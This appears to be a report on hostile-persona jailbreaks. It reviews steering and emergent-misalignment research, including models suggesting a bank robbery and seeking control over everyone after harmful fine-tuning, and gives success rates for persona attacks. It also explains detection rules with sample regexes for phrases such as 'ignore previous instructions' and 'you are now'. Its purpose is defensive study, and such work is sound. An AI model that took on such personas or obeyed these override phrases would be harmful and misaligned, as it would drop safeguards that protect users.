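The result, **v**, is a direction in the space of the model's internal states. Researchers can measure how far the model's state has moved along **v**, or add a multiple of **v** to that state as the model writes, which they call steering. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises the finding that these vectors track and control changes caused by both prompts and further training. This supports the idea that a prompt and a training run can move a model in similar directions, though the prompt's effect lasts only while the prompt is present.

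One of the usual traits is "evil", which resembles a hostile persona. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines it as seeking to harm and manipulate humans out of malice and hatred, deceiving them, and enjoying their pain. A jailbreak writer wants a narrower character, one who scorns people but gives them correct answers. A model that moved far along the "evil" direction might be a poor source of information.

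Steering can produce the persona's voice. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives an example in which the model continues a bland sentence about a person who finds a flaw in a system. When steered towards "evil", the model wrote about someone eager to wreak havoc on the whole world. An automatic judge gave the passage 90 out of 100 for evil and 88 for coherence.

A model can sound villainous without giving harmful answers, however, so it matters more whether a change of character weakens refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested this on two small open models with 313 forbidden requests. When they steered the models towards a merely compliant character, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 69.0 to 31.9 per cent.

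Many of the new replies were useless. Of Llama's replies, 42 per cent complied with the request and 56 per cent were incoherent or leaked only fragments. The compliant direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, scoring −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen on a scale where −1 means opposite and 0 means unrelated. Yet when Zhong and Li removed the compliant direction at one late stage of Llama's processing, refusals returned to 96.8 per cent. Removing a random direction had no such effect. They conclude that the model still computed a signal to refuse, but that the persona stopped it from reaching the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues' measurements on role-play prompts suggest something similar.

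This is good evidence that character and refusal interact even without hostility. Zhong and Li also extracted directions for "evil", "hostile", "callous" and "arrogant" characters and found that steering along them made the models' replies more hostile, but did not test whether it affected refusal. Direct steering may push a model further than any prompt can.

### Emergent misalignment and the "toxic persona"

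Some evidence about hostile characters comes from training. Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. They called this spread of bad behaviour beyond the narrow training task "emergent misalignment".

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A few of its 44 test questions asked for the model's opinion of humans. The researchers counted a reply as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.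 The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it does not depend on safety training breaking down.

To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

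The strongest of the ten features, called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Boosting it in ordinary GPT-4o made the model sound like a comic-book villain. When offered any wish, the steered model asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Suppressing the same feature in the badly trained models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and one responds to scathing reviews. A persona that insults its users might activate those too, but the experiments did not test this.

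The results so far come from training and direct steering, but Wang and colleagues also tested the toxic persona feature on prompts. They ran GPT-4o on 15,000 prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues and 15,000 harmless instructions, and had another model pick out the persona jailbreaks. The feature separated these from the harmless instructions with a score of 0.96 and from the rest of the jailbreak collection with a score of 0.93. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen prompt of the other kind, so random guessing would score 0.5.

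Wang and colleagues describe all 15,000 prompts as jailbreaks, but only about nine per cent of the roughly 15,000 prompts that Shen and colleagues collected were jailbreaks. If most of the comparison prompts were ordinary ones, the 0.93 is weaker evidence of how persona jailbreaks differ from other jailbreaks. The feature also responds when users paste in offensive passages, so part of its activity may reflect offensive text in the prompt rather than a character the model has adopted. Wang and colleagues also did not suppress the feature during a persona jailbreak to see whether the model would refuse again. The feature is strongly linked to such prompts, but these tests do not show that it makes them work.

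When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong advice, its written reasoning began to mention characters other than ChatGPT, including "AntiGPT", an "edgy persona" and DAN, though nobody had prompted it to play them. The training seems to have brought out characters, including some from jailbreak culture, that the model had already learned from its earlier training data.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Training on bad examples strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering a single feature produced misaligned replies up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring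 stories about villains, domination and harmful power. A hostile-persona prompt probably draws on the same kinds of stories.

A prompt affects one conversation, while bad training affects every conversation until somebody corrects it. Correction can be quick. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to almost eliminate the misalignment caused by training on flawed code. Training and prompting can also reinforce each other. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained towards an evil character gave usable malicious content when the prompt's framing matched that character.

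The mixture formula accounts for changes in the characters' weights, but harmful training may also damage the set of characters itself. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared models playing various characters before and after such training, and found signs that they had become worse at keeping the characters apart. A prompt cannot do lasting damage of this kind, so emergent misalignment is an imperfect guide to what happens in a jailbreak.

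### What persona attacks have achieved

Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues (2023) produced an early collection of prompts that give a model a character likely to comply with a particular kind of harmful request. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested 1,100 combinations of these prompts and harmful questions on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Depending on the model, 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the models received the question alone. The characters, who included a violent environmentalist and an author who wanted to subjugate women, had causes to promote and were hostile to particular groups or businesses.

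*Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023) had more mixed results. Characters with villainous associations worked better than those with ordinary names, but models tended to drop the role when a user made an openly harmful request. Google's Gemini refused to create a black-hat hacker character at all.

A persona can also remove refusals without producing much harmful content. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used personas that cut GPT-4o-mini's refusals on one set of harmful requests from 98.7 to 1.3 per cent. The share of replies with harmful content barely changed, from 4.8 to 5.0 per cent, because the model mostly talked around the requests instead of refusing them. Personas were more effective when combined with a persuasion-based attack, raising its success rate from 48.1 to 68.1 per cent.

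These results make refusal a poor measure of a hostile persona's success. A model could drop its apologies and insult the user for several paragraphs without revealing anything. Someone counting refusals would record this as a successful jailbreak unless they also checked the content.

### Whether hostility helps

Prompts that set up a hostile persona normally also give the model permission to break the rules, and often forbid it to refuse. None of these studies keeps those instructions fixed while changing only the character's attitude, for example from friendly to indifferent to contemptuous, so they don't measure what hostility itself adds.

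In the nearest comparison, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B one of 275 roles and an unrelated question, then followed up with a harmful request. The further the role had moved the model from its usual assistant character, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon produced more harmful answers. This suggests that malice matters as well as the loss of the assistant's identity. However, the demon role also implies permission to do forbidden things, which could account for some of the difference. The AIM experiment by Yu and colleagues has the same ambiguity.

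Other results suggest that a persona need not be hostile to weaken refusal. Zhong and Li weakened it with a compliant character. Chowdhury and colleagues used professional characters within complete role-play prompts, which lowered average refusal rates from 41.0–99.4 per cent to 0–10.4 per cent. For three of the four models, the researchers also removed a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, which may account for part of the drop.

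Open hostility may even make refusal more likely, because the model can object to the persona as well as the request. In an example from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gemma-3-27B was prompted to play a sadistic character. It refused, saying the role itself was harmful, and talked about empathy and growth instead. After a small intervention on the model's internals, it answered the same prompt as a gloating villain. The model could evidently play the part, and its safety training had kept it from doing so. This is one pair of replies from one model, but Gemini's refusal to create a hacker fits the pattern.

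A model may also accept the role and play it badly. *Too Good to be Bad* found that safety training makes models less convincing as villains. A model that plays a hostile persona mildly may still show the concern for people that the persona is meant to exclude.

Wei and colleagues' results show that a character's wickedness does not by itself determine whether a jailbreak works, and that where the prompt is placed can matter a great deal. On GPT-4, AIM obtained answers to 75 per cent of the 32 requests and the evil confidant to none, though both are immoral characters. When the researchers moved the evil confidant's text from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, it succeeded 53 per cent of the time on GPT-4 and 88 per cent on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

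Making the persona malicious probably helps a jailbreak once the model is playing the role, but it may also make the model less likely to take on the role. No one has measured whether contempt for humans in particular has any effect.

### Old persona prompts and current models

Personas remain effective against many open models. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) gave five open models harmful personas, a broader category than hostile personas, and scored how harmful their replies were. The last column shows the score after extra training by direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

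| Model | No persona | Harmful persona | Harmful persona after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.113 | 0.619 | 0.373 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.078 | 0.647 | 0.357 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 | 0.574 | 0.176 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.035 | 0.420 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.026 | 0.616 | 0.196 |

The extra training reduced harm more than it reduced the models' faithfulness to their characters. In Gemma 3 12B, for instance, the harm score fell by almost half and the faithfulness score by about a tenth. Developers may therefore be able to make role play safer without giving it up, although harm scores were still much higher with a persona than without one.

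*When Personas Become Harmful* and *The Assistant Axis* are from 2026, but they tested models released in 2024 or 2025 that are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Their results do not show how often a persona would work on a commercial model released this year. The papers also use newer or purpose-built characters, so they do not measure how the original DAN or AIM prompts perform today.

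The most recent result for those prompts is Future AGI's report that GPT-5.5 blocked them. The result is somewhat more credible because Future AGI sells protection against jailbreaks, so it has little reason to exaggerate how well a model protects itself. It also fits the decline that Shen and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5 during 2023. But both results concern well-known prompts that developers have had plenty of time to study. A new hostile persona with different wording could do better, and the failure of the old ones gives little indication of how much better.

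## How a detection rule is written, tested and run

Someone writing a signature rule for hostile personas picks markers from known prompts, turns each into a pattern and decides which combination of matches should trigger the rule. The software that runs the rule usually cleans up the incoming text first. Somebody also has to decide whether to log a match, issue a warning or block the request.

Agent Threat Rules (ATR), the open collection that pkgstats summarises, records most of these decisions in a single file format. In June 2026 it had 652 rules for attacks on AI agents, models that can use tools and carry out tasks. ATR puts the DAN family under "agent manipulation", a category of 106 rules that also covers other role-play tricks and some quite different attacks. Its summary of the category lists no rule for AI characters that despise people, so the hostile-persona rule below is an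 invented example.

### From marker to pattern

A good marker appears often in attacks, appears rarely in harmless text, and is hard for attackers to leave out. Few markers meet all three conditions. The name DAN is rare in ordinary writing, but an attacker can easily replace it. Contempt for humans is harder to remove from a hostile persona because it defines the character, but attackers can express it in many ways.

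Once the writer has chosen a marker, a regular expression can cover several wordings of it at once. ATR's sample rule searches for a well-known prompt-injection phrase with this pattern:

`(?i)ignore (?:all )?previous instructions`

The `(?i)` makes the pattern match capital and small letters alike. The question mark after the bracketed "all" makes that word optional. Everything else must appear exactly as written, including the single spaces.

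InnerWarden's *ATR — Agent Threat Rules*, a separate set of 71 rules in a similar format, has a sample rule for the same attack. Its pattern also accepts "disregard" and any amount of space between words, but does not allow the word "all". It would therefore miss the sentence that InnerWarden uses to demonstrate its software, unless the full rule contains other patterns.

Normalisation means converting text to a standard form before searching it. The software might turn line breaks and repeated spaces into single spaces, replace unusual versions of a letter with the ordinary one, and remove invisible characters. The rule's writer then doesn't have to anticipate every variation in every pattern. But normalisation can destroy evidence, since invisible characters in a chat message are suspicious in themselves. A careful operator would check for them before removing them, and would keep the original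 text for anyone who later reviews the match.

### The parts of an ATR rule

An ATR rule is a YAML file, which is plain text arranged in labelled and indented lines. A program called an engine reads the rules and compares them with messages and other text. ATR provides an engine in TypeScript, a programming language, as well as a Python version. The main fields of a rule are as follows:

| Field | Contents |
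|---|---|
| id | A permanent identifier with a year and a number; companies can use their own prefix for private rules |
| title and description | What the rule is meant to detect |
| status and maturity | Whether the rule is in use, and how far its development has progressed |
| severity | Informational, low, medium, high or critical |
| scan_target | The kind of material to check, such as an agent's exchanges with its tools or a file of instructions it can load |
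| detection | The patterns, the part of the input each applies to, and whether one match is enough |
| references | Related entries in public catalogues of AI attacks |
| test_cases | Texts that should trigger the rule and texts that should not |

Besides regular expressions, *pyATR*, the documentation for Agent Threat Rules' Python engine, lists operators for finding a plain phrase, checking how a text begins, requiring an exact match and comparing numbers. The engine can require any one of a rule's conditions or all of them, but does not support more complicated logical expressions. It also evaluates each event separately. If a user introduces a persona in one message and removes its limits in the next, a rule that requires both will not fire unless the application submits the two messages together.

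### A rule for human-hating personas

Suppose that a company wants to detect prompts that assign the model a persona, describe contempt for humans and remove the model's limits. A simplified ATR rule could contain these lines:

```yaml
id: EXAMPLE-2026-00001
title: Human-hating persona without limits
status: draft
maturity: experimental
severity: medium
scan_target: mcp_exchange
detection:
  condition: all
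  conditions:
    - field: content
      operator: regex
      value: '(?i)\b(act as|play the part of|you are now)\b'
    - field: content
      operator: regex
      value: '(?i)\b(hates?|despises?)\s+(\w+\s+){0,3}(humans?|humanity|people)\b'
    - field: content
      operator: regex
      value: '(?i)\b(no|without)\s+(\w+\s+){0,3}(rules|limits|restrictions)\b'
```

The first pattern matches a few common phrases that assign a role. The second matches a word for hatred followed by a word for people, with up to three other words between them. The third does the same for "no" or "without" and a word for restrictions. A rule for real use would need much longer word lists. It would probably also need a pattern for the ban on refusing, which, in the experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, seemed to matter more than the character.

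The line `condition: all` requires every pattern to match but not that the matches be close together. A long article might assign a role in its introduction, mention hatred of people in the middle and discuss rules at the end. To exclude such texts, the company can limit the distance between the matches. Let *p*, *c* and *l* be the word positions of the persona, contempt and limits markers. The distance they cover is:

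span = max(*p*, *c*, *l*) − min(*p*, *c*, *l*)

If a marker appears more than once, the software uses the combination with the smallest span. With a maximum span of 100 words, markers at positions 10, 45 and 80 would trigger the rule because their span is 70, but markers at positions 200, 2,500 and 5,100 would not. A larger maximum span catches prompts with long character descriptions, but it also matches more unrelated text.

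The Python engine has no operator for distance, so the writer would have to put all three markers into one long regular expression that allows for the six orders in which they can appear. Some engines offer a shortcut called a lookahead, which checks later text without moving the search forward. A rule that relied on lookaheads would not work in every engine, because Go's standard regular-expression library and the one most Rust programs use leave them out, partly to guarantee that no pattern can take an extremely long time to run.

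### Five texts

Consider five invented texts:

- A known jailbreak tells the model to play the part of an AI that despises humanity and has no rules.
- A novelist asks the model to play the part of a ship's computer that despises its human crew, and to write the speech in which it takes control.
- A student pastes in a page from a safety paper that quotes the known jailbreak, and asks for a summary.
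- An angry user writes that he hates people and wants an answer without the usual restrictions.
- A traveller asks the model to act as a guide to Lisbon.

The table compares the company's rule, including its distance limit, with a rule that searches only for contempt and a rule that accepts any two markers.

| Text | Persona | Contempt | Limits removed | Contempt alone | Any two markers | All three, close together |
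|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Novelist's villain | Yes | Yes | No | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Quotation in a safety paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Angry user | No | Yes | Yes | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Plain role-play | Yes | No | No | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |

All the rules catch the jailbreak, but the contempt rule also produces three false alarms, while the full rule produces one. The five texts illustrate how the rules behave, but they can't be used to estimate how often the rules would be wrong in practice. The full rule would also flag the novelist's request if the ship's computer boasted that it no longer had any limits, as fictional computers often do.

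The student's text is a harder problem. It contains the same words as the jailbreak and differs in what the student wants the model to do with them. If the company told the software to ignore text in quotation marks, an attacker could quote a jailbreak and ask the model to follow it. Checking pasted documents separately from the user's own words would help in this case, but it would not settle what to do about web pages and e-mails, where a quoted jailbreak might be an example or an indirect prompt injection.

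Requiring more markers also makes the rule miss more attacks. Suppose each of the three patterns recognises its marker in 80 per cent of real hostile-persona prompts, and that the misses are independent. A rule that requires all three markers would match 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of the prompts, while a rule that requires at least two would match about 90 per cent. But the looser rule would also flag the novelist and the angry user. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, since an author who avoids one stock phrase may well avoid the others, but the trade-off remains.

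### Tests and maturity

ATR requires every rule to come with tests. An experimental rule needs at least one text that should trigger it (a true positive) and one that should not (a true negative), while a stable rule needs at least five of each. The sample rule's true negative is a request to ignore a typo in an earlier message, a useful test because it is harmless but shares two important words with the attack.

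The Python engine's test command runs the rule on these texts and reports an error if any result is wrong. A separate command checks that the file has the required fields and properly formed conditions. A project can run both commands automatically whenever someone submits a rule.

The company could use the known jailbreak as its true positive, and the novelist, the angry user and the traveller as true negatives. The rule would pass and have enough tests for the experimental level. If the company added the student's summary request as a true negative, the rule would fail. The company would then have to improve the rule or leave that test out, and it could leave the test out and still meet the minimum numbers.

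Passing its tests is therefore weak evidence that a rule works on texts its author didn't choose. Help Net Security, a trade publication, quotes ATR's maintainer, Adam Lin, as saying that every rule had passed its own tests, yet the whole collection detected none of the attacks in two academic test sets.

Tests are more informative when other people add to them. *Contribute*, the volunteer guide for Agent Threat Rules, asks people to report harmless texts that trigger a rule. Confirmed reports become new true negatives, and confirmed ways of evading a rule also become test cases. The guide estimates that reporting an evasion takes about 15 minutes and reporting a false alarm about 20, compared with one or two hours to write a whole rule. It describes evasion reports as the most valuable contribution.

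Rules can also be retired. In version 3.5.0, ATR retired a rule for a variant of DAN, and engines no longer apply it by default. An old rule takes little computing time, but it can still produce false alarms, and somebody has to understand the rule when it does.

### Log, warn or block

A rule's severity rating reflects how dangerous its target is, not how likely a match is to be correct. A high-severity rule might be wrong most of the time, so an operator who blocked every high-severity match could block many innocent users.

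Version 3.5.0 of ATR handles this with three operating modes, which it calls lanes. A rule's maturity determines where it runs:

| Mode | Rules that run | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Stable rules, with an embedding check to confirm the match | Automatic blocking |
| Alert | Stable rules and rules at the test stage | Alerts for analysts, who can compare them with other evidence |
| Hunt | All rules except retired ones | Advice and evaluation |

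Enforce produces far fewer false alarms than hunt, by ATR's own measurements, but catches fewer attacks. Enforce uses an embedding check, which compares meaning, so even a stable regular expression does not block anything by itself. Hunt is the default, mainly so that programs already using ATR keep working as before. A company that installs the rules and blocks every match without changing the mode would be blocking with the broadest setting, although ATR intends the narrowest one for that purpose.

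Once its writer had moved it out of draft, the constructed rule would begin in hunt. ATR's specification keeps drafts out of production unless the operator asks for them, though its description of hunt excludes only retired rules. An analyst could then review the matches for a few weeks to see how many came from novelists and students. With more tests and better patterns, the rule might move to alert. The quotation problem would make it a poor candidate for automatic blocking.

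An Agent Threat Rules (ATR) engine reports the matching rule's identifier and severity, and the application determines what happens next. In one of ATR's code examples, the application blocks the request if the engine's verdict is "deny". An application could instead send the request to the model and log the match, or show the user a warning.

In *atlas-detect*, another open rule library, each rule specifies the response to a match. For example, the rule for requests to write a jailbreak or another adversarial prompt has medium severity and only logs the match, while the rule for requests to poison training data has critical severity and blocks the request. This approach is simple, but a school and a security company might reasonably want different responses to the same prompt.

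### Splunk's searches for Microsoft 365 Copilot

A company can also search its records afterwards for jailbreak attempts. Splunk provides such searches for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An administrator must first export the prompts from Microsoft's compliance system and load them into Splunk, so the searches can alert somebody to an attempt but cannot stop it.

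Splunk's *M365 Copilot Jailbreak Attempts* scores each prompt by its keywords. It first selects prompts that contain at least one of six terms, such as "act as", "ignore" or "bypass". It then tries the following tests in order and uses the score from the first one that matches:

| Order | Text in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "pretend you are", with "amoral" somewhere after it | 4 |
| 2 | "act as", with "entities" somewhere after it | 3 |
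| 3 | "ignore", "bypass" or "override" | 3 |
| 4 | "rules=" | 4 |
| 5 | None of the above | 1 |

The search reports prompts that score 2 or more. Splunk gives each prompt the score for the first test it matches and does not add scores together. A prompt that contains both "override" and "rules=" scores 3, because the search stops at the third test. The same prompt without "override" would score 4, so removing a suspicious word can raise the score.

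A single keyword can also trigger the search. An employee's question about how to override the page margins in a document scores 3 and appears in the results. A prompt that starts with "pretend you are" and describes an AI that hates people scores 1 and does not appear unless it contains another listed term. Amorality is the only character trait that has a score.

Of the rules discussed here, Splunk's *M365 Copilot Impersonation Jailbreak Attack* comes closest to matching a hostile persona. It sorts role-play prompts into types, including a malicious AI persona, which it identifies by "evil", "malicious" or "harmful" with "AI" later in the text. It has no term for contempt or hatred.

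The order of the tests also causes a problem here. The search checks for seven other types before the malicious persona, including one that matches any prompt containing "pretend you are" and then "AI". If a user tells Copilot to pretend to be an evil AI in those words, the search labels the prompt as ordinary AI impersonation. It still reports the prompt, but an analyst who looks only at the malicious category won't see it.

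The impersonation search is also much broader than its name suggests. One of its opening keywords is "being", which is common in office writing. The search labels prompts that fit none of its specific types "generic role-play", and it has no minimum score to remove them. It can also match the letters "AI" inside another word. For example, if an employee asks why a filter is being blamed for blocking harmful email, "being" gets the prompt through the opening keyword check, and the "ai" in "email" completes the pattern for a malicious AI persona.

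By default, this broad search creates a finding for analysts with a risk score of 50 on Splunk's scale. The narrower jailbreak search creates only a background risk event with a score of 20. Splunk marks both searches as experimental, ships them switched off and lists their automated tests as failing. It warns that novelists, game developers and teachers may trigger the impersonation search, but leaves each company to write its own exceptions.

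RuleHound, a catalogue of detection rules, includes a Splunk search that comes closer to additive scoring because it counts indicators across a session. A persona in one message and a lasting rule in another can add to the same total, whereas ATR's Python engine would miss the combination when it checks the messages separately. However, a long, innocent session also has more chances to collect indicators.

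### Keyword rules in NOVA

NOVA is an open-source program for finding suspicious prompts. Its rules look like those of YARA, a language that security analysts use to describe malware. According to Nova-Hunting's *Nova Rules Collection*, a rule starts with a description, an author and a severity, followed by lists of things to search for and a condition that combines them.

The keyword list can contain plain phrases and regular expressions. Each entry has a name, and the rule's condition can refer to one entry by name or to the whole list. So a writer could add another expression for contempt without changing the condition, or change how many markers the rule needs without rewriting any expressions.

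A NOVA rule can also compare a prompt's meaning with a sample sentence or ask a language model a question about the prompt. In the collection's template, a match from any one of these methods triggers the rule. ATR's enforce mode instead requires the regular expression and the embedding check to agree. Accepting any single match should find more attacks than requiring agreement, but it should also produce more false alarms.

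Nova-Hunting's collection includes general rules for jailbreaks, prompt injections and hidden Unicode characters. Three others are based on incidents and describe how particular hacking groups used language models. An analyst can run a rule from the command line on one prompt or a whole file of prompts, so it is easy to test a new pattern on old records before using it on live traffic.

### Why teams use these rules

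Signature rules have obvious weaknesses, but security teams use them because they are practical. Searching a prompt for a few hundred patterns takes far less computing than asking a language model about it, so the software can check every message without a noticeable delay. It also does not require sending private text to another company.

A match is also easy to explain. The engine gives the analyst a rule number, so the analyst can look up the pattern and see which words triggered it. If the rule flagged a novel by mistake, the analyst can usually tell why and propose a change. The same text and rule always give the same result, so the analyst can check whether the change worked.

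Rules are easy to share because they are short text files. ATR can convert its rules into searches for Splunk and Elastic, another log-search product, and can check a software project whenever its code changes. ATR reports that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit updates its copy of the rules every week, that Cisco uses the full set in a scanner for agent skills, and that Gen Digital, the owner of Norton and Avast, has merged a rule pack. New adopters can add themselves to ATR's list without prior approval, but ATR links to public code changes for these three integrations.

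Outside projects also list or refer to ATR rules. MISP, an open platform on which organisations share information about security threats, listed 336 of them in June 2026. That was only about half as many as ATR itself had that month, so an organisation relying on a copy may lack the newest rules. FINOS's *Agent Threat Rules (ATR)*, a page in the financial industry's open-source framework for AI governance, refers to individual rules on subjects such as tampering with an agent's memory.

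New rules can appear quickly. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two vulnerabilities in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building AI agents. Four days later, Microsoft's Copilot coding agent proposed a set of tests on the assumption that ATR could detect attacks on these vulnerabilities. ATR published two new rules 2 hours and 16 minutes later, but they matched only two of the four test inputs. Those rules were for software vulnerabilities. A persona rule might be quicker to write but harder to get right, because a persona has no fixed code to search for.

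The collection has grown at a similar pace. *The Collapse of Trust* (2026), a preprint about the project, counted 113 rules in April 2026, about a sixth of the June total. Automation may explain part of the increase. The contribution guide describes a process in which a language model analyses a new attack and drafts the rule and its tests before people review it. As the total rose from the 419 rules that pkgstats counted to 652, agent manipulation grew only from 99 rules to 106, while prompt injection, which includes what ATR calls persona hijacking, grew from 108 to 223.

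Much of this depends on Lin, who maintains ATR alone. The project describes its specification as a working draft and plans to submit it to a standards body, but the nine-member committee that would take over its governance did not yet exist in June 2026. In a funding application on Manifund, a site where donors support individual projects, Lin wrote that he was living off his savings while working on ATR, and that he wanted to pay for an independent security audit and bring in one or two more maintainers.

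## False alarms and the rarity of real attacks

A rule that searches for words associated with hostile personas may also match legitimate texts. Novelists and game designers invent machines that despise their makers, journalists report on chatbots that insult people, and safety researchers collect the prompts behind such insults. Content moderators paste abusive comments into a model and ask whether they break the rules. A typical company will probably see many more of these texts than real attacks.

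### Whose hostility it is

Hostile words in a prompt may express the user's own feelings, as when an angry customer insults a chatbot. They may also come from a text the user is writing, quoting or asking about. In a hostile-persona prompt, the user asks the model to play a hostile character and may be polite while doing so.

An AI's statement that it hates humanity could be dialogue from a novel, evidence in a moderation case or part of a jailbreak, and a word search can't easily distinguish between them.

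Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude Hostile Prompt Sentiment* looks for hostility in prompts sent to Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. It has seven lists of phrases, covering insults, threats, demands and orders to obey. Each list adds 20 to 35 points to a prompt's score if any of its phrases appears. A prompt counts as low risk at 15 points, medium at 30 and high at 60, so the search reports any prompt that contains even one listed phrase.

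Nearly all the phrases are things an angry person might type to a chatbot, and none is an instruction to the model to hate anybody. The search therefore measures the user's anger and can miss a hostile persona. It may flag one if the prompt's ban on refusing includes an order to obey, but it would also flag a friendly persona with the same order.

The search also skips prompts of 2,000 characters or more. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 averaged 555 tokens, or about 2,200 characters at the usual estimate of four characters per token, so the search would skip a jailbreak of average length.

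Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude Possible Prompt Injection* covers the same traffic and is closer to a persona rule. It checks for five signals:

- an instruction to disregard earlier instructions
- a well-known jailbreak term
- an attempt to read the developer's instructions
- a phrase that assigns a persona
- a weaker phrase such as "you must" or "from now on"

A persona phrase or a weaker phrase triggers the search only when it appears with another signal, while any other kind of signal triggers it alone. This should keep simple role play from being flagged, but the lists overlap. "Act as if you" is a persona phrase that contains the weaker phrase "act as", so those four words are enough to trigger the search.

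The following invented prompts show how differently the two searches behave:

| Prompt | Hostility | Sentiment search | Injection search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer calls the model a "stupid bot" and adds "I will report this company" | The user's own | Reported, medium risk (50) | Not reported |
| An employee asks for advice about a partner who says "you are worthless" and "I own you" | In quoted speech | Reported, high risk (65) | Not reported |
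| A jailbreak tells the model to play the part of an AI that despises humanity and has no rules | Assigned to the model | Not reported | Not reported |
| A job-seeker writes "act as if you were interviewing me" | None | Not reported | Reported |
| A user asks "who do you think will win the election?" | None | Reported, low risk (20) | Not reported |

The injection search would flag the jailbreak if the prompt said "no restrictions" instead of "no rules", but it would also flag a traveller's request for a train ticket with no restrictions.

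Splunk warns that the phrases have a "high benign base rate" and that a match alone is not evidence of an attack. It names role play and creative writing as sources of false positives. The search raises no alert and only produces a list for analysts to review. Splunk suggests checking whether the phrase appeared in the middle of a conversation, whether it came from a retrieved document, whether the user kept trying after a refusal, and whether a request for restricted data or tools followed.

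### One attack in a thousand prompts

ATR tested version 3.5.0 of its rules on about 65,000 harmless samples. Hunt mode, which runs nearly every rule, flagged about 9 per cent of them, or roughly 5,850. Enforce mode, which runs only mature rules and adds a check on meaning, flagged about 0.24 per cent, or roughly 156. ATR publishes the two rates separately because a single overall figure could obscure the higher one.

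An analyst can't tell from these rates alone how many alarms will be real, because precision also depends on how common attacks are. Let *a* be the share of prompts that are attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Then:

precision = (*a* × *r*) / (*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

Suppose a company receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. In ATR's tests, the rules caught 97.2 per cent of 650 jailbreaks posted online. The 50 per cent recall in the second row is an assumption, because ATR says only that enforce mode catches fewer attacks than hunt mode.

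| Mode | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt (97.2% recall, 9% false positives) | 972 | 28 | 89,910 | 1.1% |
| Enforce (50% recall, 0.24% false positives) | 500 | 500 | 2,398 | 17% |

In hunt mode, the company would have about 92 false alarms for every correct one. If an analyst spent one minute on each alarm, the review would take about 1,515 hours. In enforce mode, the review would take about 48 hours, but the company would miss half the attacks.

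A false-positive rate that sounds low can still be far too high. For half the alarms in hunt mode to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent, or one harmless prompt in a thousand.

Few companies know how common attacks are in their traffic, so it makes sense to calculate precision for several possible rates. If 1 per cent of the prompts were attacks, precision would be about 10 per cent in hunt mode and 68 per cent in enforce mode. If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, precision would be about 0.1 per cent in hunt mode and 2 per cent in enforce mode. Hostile personas are only a small part of all jailbreaks, so the rate would be even lower for a company looking only for them.

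Accuracy, the share of prompts that a detector classifies correctly, is misleading when attacks are rare. A program that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9 per cent of the company's prompts correctly while missing every attack. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) gives a real example from a public collection of attempts to hijack an e-mail assistant. Fewer than 1 per cent of the attempts fully succeeded, so a program that always predicted failure would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

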